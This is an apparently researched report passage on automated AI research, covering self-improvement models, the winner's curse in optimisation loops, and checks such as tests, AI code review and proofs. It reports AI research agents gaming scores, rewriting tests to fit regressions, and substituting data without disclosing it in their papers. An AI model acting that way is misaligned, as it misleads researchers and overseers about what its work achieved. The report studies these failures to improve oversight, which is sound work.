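It lists hard-to-automate tasks, a lack of real-world data, and computing power as bottlenecks. It does not list errors, though it predicts that humans will have less time to review research as AI does more of it. Finding regressions could fit either of the last two possibilities. It might remain a slow human task, or each new generation of tools might require new forms of checking.

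Cunningham and colleagues offer the most precise account, a set of economic models of when AI progress would speed itself up without additional people or computing power. In the version they tested against data, this happens if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI} > 1$$

Each term measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. The economists estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point corresponded to a gain of about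 9%. The economists consider even that an overestimate, but they think the effect is getting stronger.

None of these models contains a term for errors or rework. A note by two of the economists, published by METR (2026), lists reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but does not list accumulated error. The two economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

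It is easy to see roughly what such a term would do. Suppose a share $s$ of all research effort goes into finding and repairing regressions, which leaves $1-s$ for new work. If $s$ is always 10%, research is slower than it could be, but each gain in capability still raises useful effort by the same percentage, so the condition for acceleration does not change. It changes only if $s$ moves as models improve. If one more point on the index raised total effort by 9% but also raised the share lost to repairs from 10% to 12%, useful effort would grow by

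$$1.09 \times \frac{0.88}{0.90} - 1 \approx 6.6\%$$

If better models instead cut the share to 8%, useful effort would grow by about 11%. The 9% may already include part of this effect, because staff who estimate their own output can account for the repairs they know about, though not for regressions that nobody has found.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, leaves more room for errors. The model compares how strongly better AI speeds up later research, $a$, with how quickly further progress becomes harder, $\sigma$. Only a fraction $\chi$ of the potential gain survives evaluation and integration into the next system. Progress amplifies itself if

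$$\frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

Burtsev notes that human review and other bottlenecks can lower $\chi$ as the volume of work rises. If $a/\sigma$ were 1.2, a fall in $\chi$ from 0.9 to 0.8 would reduce their product from 1.08 to 0.96, and improvements that had been amplifying themselves would begin to fade. More computing power or researchers would speed up the work but, in the basic version of the model, would not bring the product back above 1.

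Even this model covers only part of the problem. Because $\chi$ cannot fall below zero, the model can represent a contribution that fails its evaluation and adds nothing, but not a silent regression that passes and makes the next system worse than if nobody had changed anything. A silent regression can also spoil the experiments that researchers use to decide what to try next, and counting repairs would not capture that damage.

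## How hidden errors distort research conclusions

Errors that people notice slow research while they are repaired, but unnoticed errors can be worse because they produce wrong results that look normal. The gradient-accumulation error, for example, could have led a researcher to conclude that accumulation is an inferior method. The error would not have delayed the experiment, but every later decision about batch size would have been based on a false result.

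A hidden error can lead a team to adopt a change that is useless or harmful, or to abandon an idea that works. The second mistake is often harder to correct, because researchers seldom repeat an experiment that seems to have failed.

### Edit, run, keep

Much automated research follows a simple loop. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described autoresearch, a small system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model:

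1. The agent edits the training code, the only file it may change.
2. The program trains a model for five minutes.
3. It measures the model's loss on text kept out of training.
4. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Because luck in the original runs could not have carried over to a different model, this is good evidence that the edits help as a group, but it does not show that each one helps.

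A writer for the technical publisher O'Reilly ran the same system overnight. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine and lowered the loss by 5.9%. But a linter, a program that tidies code, changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after each save. The agent checked the saved edits rather than the file that ran, so it kept testing ideas at a learning rate it had not chosen. This wasted about four hours of computing. The writer checked the logs and found the problem only because the scores had stopped improving.

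### When most accepted edits do nothing

Two runs of identical training code can give different scores, so some useless edits will look like improvements. Suppose a team tests 1,000 edits, of which 3% truly help. (Karpathy's agent kept 2.9%.) The test detects 80% of the helpful edits, a figure that statisticians call its power, and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. The team then accepts 24 of the 30 helpful edits and 48.5 of the 970 useless ones, on average. With $p$ for the share of edits that help, $w$ for the power and $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate, the share of accepted edits that do nothing is

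$$\frac{\alpha(1-p)}{\alpha(1-p)+wp} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.97}{0.05 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.03} \approx 67\%$$

If the team independently retests each accepted edit once, about 19 helpful edits and 2.4 useless ones remain, and the useless share falls to 11%. The retest needs only about 73 extra runs, but it discards five helpful edits.

The result depends heavily on how many edits help in the first place:

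| Edits that truly help | Useless share of accepted edits | After one independent retest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 3% |
| 3% | 67% | 11% |
| 1% | 86% | 28% |

A loop tends to move down this table as it runs, because the easy gains come first. In logs analysed in *Rehearse* (2026), the share of an agent's changes that improved the score fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Smaller gains are also harder to distinguish from noise, so statistical power falls too.

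Autoresearch keeps any edit that beats the best score so far, rather than applying a 5% threshold. This rule rejects most useless edits. If all the edits were useless and each run's luck were independent, the hundredth edit would have about a 1% chance of setting a record, and 700 edits would produce about six records. But a lucky record can also block real improvements. After 100 equally good runs, the best score is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so an edit that truly improves the score by one standard deviation has only about a 7% chance of being accepted.

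### How large the inflation is

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured these effects in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final instruction's score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points too high when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

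The title refers to a known problem with auctions, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Here the edit with the highest score is often the one whose score benefited most from chance, and it may even be harmful. If an edit lowers accuracy by 2 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the edit will appear to be an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases will show an average gain of about 1 point. Harmful edits were common in these loops. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would have replaced.

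Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final instructions than simply keeping the highest-scoring version, possibly because the blocking effect described above already makes the simple rule conservative. Measuring the gain on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The clearest harm in these experiments was therefore an inaccurate estimate of progress.

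Larger test sets reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran 200-round loops that improved a program for classifying land by its forest cover, using 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. Depending on the acceptance method, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. *BRIDGE* (2026) found similar rates, 12.5% to 25.6%, when a simple rule accepted model updates. These rates are far below the 67% in the worked example, which assumes that useful edits are rare.

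A single run can mislead in the same way. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of software that learns to detect faked medical images, the best configuration scored 87.0 in one run but 76.5 and 74.5 in two repeats. The average of all three runs, 79.3, was no better than the score of the same system without any learning. *Phantom Gains* (2026) applied a common measure of progress in self-training to a model that had received no training, and got a rate of 0.28 when the correct value was zero.

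### Bugs that raise the score

Repeating a run can show that a result was due to luck, because luck varies between runs, but it won't expose a bug that is in the code every time. For example, if an edit accidentally puts test answers into the training data, the score will rise in every run.

The loop also tends to keep bugs that raise the score. Edits with such bugs pass the comparison, while edits with bugs that lower the score usually fail it and the agent reverts them. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 edits in the earlier example contain a bug that raises the score. They make up about 6% of the edits accepted at first. After the retest removes most of the lucky edits, the same five make up 19%. The retest makes the accepted edits more reliable overall, but bugs account for a much larger share of the remaining errors.

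People also question high scores less than low ones, so they are unlikely to catch the score-raising bugs that the loop lets through. Bugs that lower the score can mislead too, if they occur in the code that implements a good idea. The agent then reverts the idea along with the bug and logs the idea as a failure.

In *AIRA2*, a paper on a research agent built at Meta, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report that bugs had inflated validation scores in earlier systems and that random differences in how agents split the data had let weaker solutions survive. AIRA2 therefore uses one fixed split, hides the answers from the agents, scores every solution in a separate environment and picks the final solution using data kept out of the search. With these changes, its results kept improving with more time, beating 81.5% of human competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Earlier agents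 had got worse in long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused most of this decline, which researchers had attributed to overfitting.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides further evidence that ordinary research loops overfit less than theory allows. A Claude agent searched for good models on eight datasets, and its strategy was then summarized in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, which saw neither the first agent's code nor the validation data, rebuilt the model from that summary and got nearly the same performance. A gain that depended on quirks of the validation data would have disappeared, because the summary was too short to describe them.

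The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. So the loop does not necessarily produce misleading results. Most of these tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples, compared with as few as 16 in Hu and Tang's loops, and the agents normally saw only a score. Rebuilding a model from a short description should also expose many bugs in the original training code, but not an error in evaluation code that both agents share.

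### Selective reporting by AI research systems

Some systems automate a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the models could not have memorized the answers.

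Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that doesn't use the test labels can then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a higher score suggests that the system has used them. They found no such use in 40 runs. But four of The AI Scientist v2's runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. In those runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated, and some of the papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two runs, once to speed up the experiment. The code ran as written, so the fault was in the choice of data and in the reporting.

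The systems chose metrics arbitrarily but apparently not dishonestly. Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one was listed first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

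The most serious finding concerns how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
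|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly chose methods by test score. A high test score is evidence that a method works, so the chosen method may be a good one, but its reported score is not trustworthy because the system used the same data to select the method and to grade it. The systems' human developers introduced this design fault by showing test results to the component that selects the method. The models involved, such as o3-mini, are much weaker than current ones, but a stronger model in the same design would face the same bias.

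Outsiders often lack the records they would need to find such problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Readers who have only the code can see how an experiment works, but not how many other experiments the system ran and left out.

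### Good engineering and poor judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate research ability from skill at raising a score. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

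The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. The agents then rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had hand-picked or generated. Their papers presented the negative results as substantive findings, but the experiments were so small that their power, in the terms of the worked example, was too low for a failed test to mean much.

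Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Poor judgement therefore explains these failures better than faulty code does. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

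Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably matter less for such low grades than for a borderline paper. Newer models have also appeared since, and the study cannot show how they would perform.

### Agents that build their own tests

In most of these experiments, people chose what to measure, which a fully automated research system would have to do itself. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents three hours and $200 each to build a cheap set of tests for coding, office work and reasoning. The tests were supposed to rank 13 AI models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks, most of which are expensive to run.

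The best set ranked about 75% of model pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and no set could exceed about 91% because the established benchmarks disagree with one another. A random sample of 120 public tasks, for which people chose the number from each source, reached 68%. When Zhang and colleagues compared the sets on the same models, only four of the eight agent-built sets that ran to completion beat that sample.

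A research loop that used the best of these sets to choose between two models would choose wrongly about one time in four. It would probably do worse with successive versions of one model, which differ less than the 13 models in the study. Some of the faults were in the implementation. Certain tests cut answers short, and one agent's set ran out of budget before grading every model. Other faults were in the metric, such as a score that depended mostly on a few questions. Each agent made only one attempt, so the study is weak evidence about which agent is best at this work.

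Established benchmarks can also mislead. In RSI Arena, ten agents each trained an assistant, and people compared the resulting models' answers. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth. This could happen without any error, because AIME has 30 questions, all on competition mathematics, and people wanted help with other things. Scores on 12 benchmarks combined agreed with users much better, with a correlation of 0.73, and Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 for one benchmark built from realistic chat requests.

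An agent that optimized the mathematics score would have made a real improvement that its users did not value much. Optimizing for users' votes is also risky, because the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a clear winner. After the agents trained their models further on such votes, changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in user ratings, although ten models are too few to establish this firmly.

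MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model lost the answer format in the second round, which lowered its benchmark score. An agent that saw only the score might have wrongly concluded that the new training data had damaged the model's reasoning, and discarded useful data.

### A large gain and a difficult transfer

The strongest case for automated research on a measurable problem comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

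$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 and the student would score 80 after training on correct labels, a student that scores 75 after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97, for about $18,000.

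Part of that gain may be the winner's curse. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Whether or not an agent does this on purpose, it inflates the reported score much as a bug could.

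The tests on new data are more informative, and they make it unlikely that the whole gain was an illusion. The agents had developed their methods using data on which chat answers people preferred, and Wen and colleagues applied two of these methods to mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's own initial guesses, which were much weaker in coding.

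Wen and colleagues had less success with a production model. They tried one of the top methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers. The method may also have depended on features of the small models. Neither explanation requires a coding error, and one trial is not enough to decide between them.

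A follow-up from Anthropic in August 2026 gave better results. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and the company tested their methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on these benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also spent 60 hours working on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

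The agents did not use the hidden benchmarks to choose their methods, so lucky selection is much less likely to explain these gains. Side effects are harder to rule out. Anthropic rejected any method that reduced the model's performance on a fixed list of abilities, but says the accepted methods may have damaged other abilities it did not measure.

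## Checks before a change is merged

The best place to stop a regression is the pull request, because later experiments can inherit an error only once it has been merged. A team can test the change, compare the new program with the old one, have an AI model review the edit, or prove that the edit is correct. Each method misses some regressions, and more get through when the methods miss the same ones.

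### Choosing which tests to run

Rerunning all the tests on a large project can take hours, and an agent may edit the code dozens of times during one task. Test selection saves time by running only the tests that an edit could affect.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a test selection tool for agents that work on Python code:

1. The tool parses every file and records which functions call each other and which files import each other.
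2. It links each test to the code it exercises, partly by file name, so that `test_ratings.py` belongs to `ratings.py`.
3. It lists the related tests for each source file. Some test the code directly, some reach it through up to three function calls, and some only import the file.
4. The agent gets this list as a text file. After an edit, it looks up the files it changed, runs the tests listed for them and repairs whatever fails.

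In the shop example, the list for `average_rating` would include a test of the home page if that page calls a function that calls `average_rating`.

Alonso and colleagues tried the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. They also tried instructing the agent to write tests before the fix, without telling it which existing tests to run.

| | No extra instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and test list |
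|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke all of them | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the list, but very few patches account for the drop. Two patches to the Astropy library broke 402 of the 562 tests that failed without extra instructions. Excluding those two tasks, the share of broken tests is 1.8% with no extra instructions and 1.7% with the list. The increase under test-first instructions is just as concentrated, with four patches breaking 683 of the 799 tests. The share of patches that broke something did not fall.

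The list may help to prevent patches that break everything, since running even one relevant test would expose them. But the difference, one such patch against three, is too small to be sure. Alonso and colleagues suggest that long instructions left the small model less room for the code, so the test-first result may not apply to stronger models. Mehta gave GPT-5 a similar instruction, and it made almost no difference.

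Tracing dependencies also misses some tests. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler form of tracing on 314 changes to Java projects in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*. This method found about 74% of the tests that the changes had broken, and only about 2% of the tests it listed needed any update. Running only selected tests is therefore useful for quick feedback while an agent works, but the team should still run the full set before merging.

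### How much the tests can detect

Even the full set of tests can detect a regression only in code that it runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) found that in merged pull requests by 2025 agents, existing tests ran 61.5% of the Java lines that the agents added or changed, but only 27.0% of the Python lines. Many of those lines belonged to new features, which existing tests could hardly cover, so the figures overstate the gap in test coverage for regressions.

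About half of the agents' pull requests that changed program code did not change the tests. When agents did change the tests of a Python project, coverage of the new lines rose only from 24.8% to 34.5%. Error handling had the least coverage: in both languages, more than 80% of the lines in error-catching blocks were untested. Changes in error handling were also the clearest warning sign in the CodeThread experiment.

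Coverage shows only that a test ran a line, and a test can run a line without checking its result. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault called a mutant, and runs the tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Here are three mutants of the corrected `withdraw` function from the bank example, with its two original tests:

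| Mutant | 30 from 100 (should be 70) | 50 from 50 (should be 0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount > balance` becomes `amount >= balance` | 70 | refused | caught |
| `balance - amount` becomes `balance + amount` | 130 | 100 | caught |
| `amount > balance` becomes `False` | 70 | 0 | missed |

The score is two out of three, and the programmer can catch the missed mutant by adding a test for overdrawing. The method takes a lot of computing because some or all of the tests must run again for every mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them.

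Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, tested about 56,000 mutants in code that 145 pull requests had changed. The projects' own tests caught 58.6% of them in the scientific library SciPy, 54.0% in the quantum-computing library Qiskit and 16.0% in the data library pandas. If we count only mutants that some test is known to catch, the scores are 78%, 74% and 21%. These scores are probably below the projects' averages, because the researchers chose pull requests with lines that the existing tests did not cover, and in pandas they studied only the code that reads and writes data. Mutants resemble typos more than misunderstandings of the task, so tests that catch most mutants may still miss errors caused by such misunderstandings.

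### Tests that agents write and edit

Agents can easily write missing tests, but a test based on the current code may encode a bug as correct behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 code changes containing a mutant (a deliberately inserted fault) that the existing tests had missed, and asked it to write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed only if the fault was present. Between 2.4% and 4.8% exposed the fault, but ordinary test generators would have discarded these tests because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

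In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call raised an error. The new test passed only if the call raised that error. A programmer who later repaired the fault would see the test fail and might mistake the repair for a regression. When the researchers carried the faults forward through later pull requests, they found that at the end of the period 83% to 91% of the tests would still fail if their fault were repaired. The model was small and saw only the code and the edit. A stronger model with a clear description of the intended behaviour would probably do better.

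An agent allowed to edit both the code and the tests has two ways to make a failing test pass. In the shop example, it could restore the check for an empty list, or it could change the test to expect a crash. With the second option, the regression remains because the agent has changed the oracle to fit it.

Shang and colleagues measured how well agents update tests. In their benchmark, TEBench, developers have already changed the program, and the agent must find and update the affected tests without changing the program itself. Seven combinations of agent software and model scored 45.7% to 49.4% on a measure that combines the share of necessary edits the agent made with the share of its edits that were necessary. Between 39% and 44% of the agents' edits matched an edit the developers had made. When only one test needed updating, the agents changed 3.6 tests on average, and each unnecessary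 edit could weaken a test that was fine.

The agents did worst on stale tests, which still pass after the change but no longer check what they should. Their average score on these was about 36%. For example, one change altered how jsoup, a library that processes web pages, indents its output. One test removed all line breaks before comparing results, so it passed with both the old and the new indentation. The developers rewrote it to compare the exact output. None of the three agents the researchers examined closely did so, because they looked for failing tests and this one didn't fail.

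The agents in TEBench had instructions to make the tests "reflect current source behavior". That is reasonable if the program is right, but an agent with the same instructions would also rewrite a test that had failed because of a real regression. The benchmark does not measure how often this happens. A team can reduce the risk by running the old tests unchanged first and requiring separate approval for any edit to an expected result.

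There is little sign that agents routinely remove inconvenient tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and Salzano, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Those involving agents added tests more often than human ones, and modified or deleted tests less often.

Agents' tests may be weaker in another way, though. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of other test commits. If a test of the shop's home page replaces `average_rating` with a mock that always returns 4.2, the test will keep passing after the real function starts to crash.

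### Comparing the new version with the old one

Differential testing, which Dristi and Dwyer used on refactorings, avoids the need to write down expected results. It also works for many changes that are meant to alter behaviour, as long as the team can say which inputs the change should not affect. In the shop example the request was to skip `None`, so the two versions should agree on every list without a `None` in it:

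```python
for ratings in random_lists(include_none=False):
    assert new_average(ratings) == old_average(ratings)
```

When the generator produces an empty list, the old version returns 0.0 and the new one crashes. Comparing the two versions reveals this difference without anyone having to think of the empty list in advance or work out the right answer for it.

Differential testing is fast for small functions, because a computer can run thousands of comparisons in seconds. It is harder for code that changes a database or depends on the time of day. The generator must also produce inputs that expose the bug, and one that always makes lists of ten ratings would miss this bug. Someone then has to decide which differences are errors, which Wang and colleagues often could not do even with the developers' own fix for comparison. The method also treats the old version as correct, so it cannot reveal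 a bug that both versions share.

Metamorphic testing can find some of those shared bugs. Instead of comparing two programs, it compares one program's results on related inputs. This is especially useful in machine learning, where nobody knows the right loss for a batch of texts, but everyone agrees that processing the batch in two parts should not change it:

```python
texts = [short_text, long_text]
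together = training_loss(texts, parts=1)
separately = training_loss(texts, parts=2)
assert abs(together - separately) < 0.001
```

The test fails with the old gradient-accumulation formula and the texts of 11 and 101 tokens from the earlier example, because `together` is about 2.18 and `separately` is 3. It would pass if the two texts were the same length.

Other relations would have exposed some of the Keras bugs. A model's measured loss should not depend on the batch size, and saving and reloading a model should not change its answers. But a program can satisfy a correct relation and still be wrong. If a bug doubled every loss, both values in the test above would double and still agree. A team therefore needs several relations, and each one covers only the kind of mistake somebody thought to look for.

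### Review by AI

An AI reviewer reads the proposed edit and its description, usually with access to the rest of the project, and returns comments or a verdict. It can catch regressions that no test covers and changes that do not match their descriptions. It can also flag correct code as wrong, which wastes the team's time.

Anthropic found that its reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This was a difficult sample, because all of those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time. But the company gives no false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge how good the reviewer is, since a reviewer that rejected every change would have caught all of the bugs.

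The largest independent test found higher detection rates. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests with a known bug from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found afterward. Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second in its five most important comments, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Its combined rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

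The reviewers were worse at catching bugs in large changes and bugs that are not visible in the edited lines. After adjusting for size and other factors, the odds of catching a bug were about half as high in pull requests that fixed another bug. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. On two large private codebases, detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the edit. The reviewers also rarely ran code, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than one turn in ten.

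This study did not measure false alarms either. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the researchers checked only whether one of them described the known bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) scored both detection and the usefulness of comments, using older models. The best systems found about a third of 174 known defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

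Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, did measure false alarms. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Claude models then reviewed each patch at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers:

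| Reviewer | Wrong patches stopped (of 55) | Correct patches stopped (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 18 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 29 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 30 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 27 | 4 | $0.008 |

If one patch in six (16.7%) is wrong before review, 8.8% of the patches that Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort are wrong. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks, so some of the reviewer's apparent misses may have been correct decisions and its true detection rate may be higher. Memory of the published fix may also have affected the results. Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of the wrong patches when it appeared to rely on that memory, compared with 46% otherwise.

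False alarms matter more when most changes are correct. Suppose a team receives 1,000 pull requests, of which 50 contain a regression. A reviewer with the detection and false-alarm rates of Opus 5.5 at high effort would object to about 27 of the 50 with a regression and about 54 of the 950 without one, so two out of three objections would be wrong. The study included only 35 correct patches, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

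A reviewer's instructions can considerably change how often it flags both faulty and correct work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model review solutions to single steps of larger scientific programming problems. Over eight readings, the model flagged 88% of the faulty solutions and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a solution to one step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step instead of the whole problem, the model flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 36% of the correct ones.

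Longer instructions do not always improve code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models reject more correct code. In Foresight-SWE, ready-made review instructions did not help agents avoid later defects.

Reviewers cannot reliably enforce unstated requirements. Dong also tested reviewers on 110 short Python functions that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57. For 44 of those, two AI raters judged that the description did not settle what the function should do.

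### Proof

A formal proof covers every input, whereas tests check a limited number and a reviewer can overlook things. A programmer writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof that the code meets the specification. The checker rejects any invalid step, so a proof it accepts is as trustworthy from a language model as from a human expert.

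The old program can serve as the specification for a refactoring, but new behaviour needs its own specification, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a programmer might specify that a sorting function must return its items in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this, because nothing requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

A formal proof also guarantees only the parts of a program that it covers. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, by generating random programs and comparing the results. They found errors in every compiler. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, the errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. Such proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of work. The 2009 proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel needed about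 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Language models can reduce that work, but someone still has to check that the specification describes what users need.

In machine-learning code, proof is best suited to parts with an exact mathematical definition. A proof could show that a function computes the correct gradient of a given loss, or that a compiled model matches the original. But it can easily leave out rounding, by treating numbers as exact, or repeated calls, by covering only one. A proof about a single call would have missed the PyTorch compiler bug that appeared only after several calls.

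Proof might not have prevented the gradient-accumulation error. If the maintainers of the transformers library had written their mistaken formula into a specification, the proof checker would have accepted the faulty code. For many other faults in training code, there is no obvious specification to check against, because no one can prove from the code that it "trains a good model".

### Whether the checks miss the same regressions

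Suppose tests catch 80% of regressions and AI review catches a third. The share that escapes both is

$$P(\text{tests miss}) \times P(\text{review misses, given that tests missed})$$

If the misses are independent, review catches a third of the 20% of regressions that the tests miss, and $0.2 \times 2/3$, or about 13%, escape both checks. With the same overall detection rate, review could instead catch only regressions that the tests also catch, in which case 20% escape, or it could catch every regression that the tests miss, in which case none do. The reviewer's detection rate on regressions that have passed the tests therefore matters more than its overall rate.

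Anthropic's figure of a third is closer to this second kind of rate, so 13% is a more realistic estimate than it would otherwise be, at least for regressions serious enough to cause an incident.

Programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations, caused most of these shared failures, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to shared readings of ambiguous specifications and to similar designs and reasoning.

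Repeated reviews by one AI model overlap even more clearly. In Dong's test on short functions, a single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty ones. If eight readings had been independent, together they would have caught

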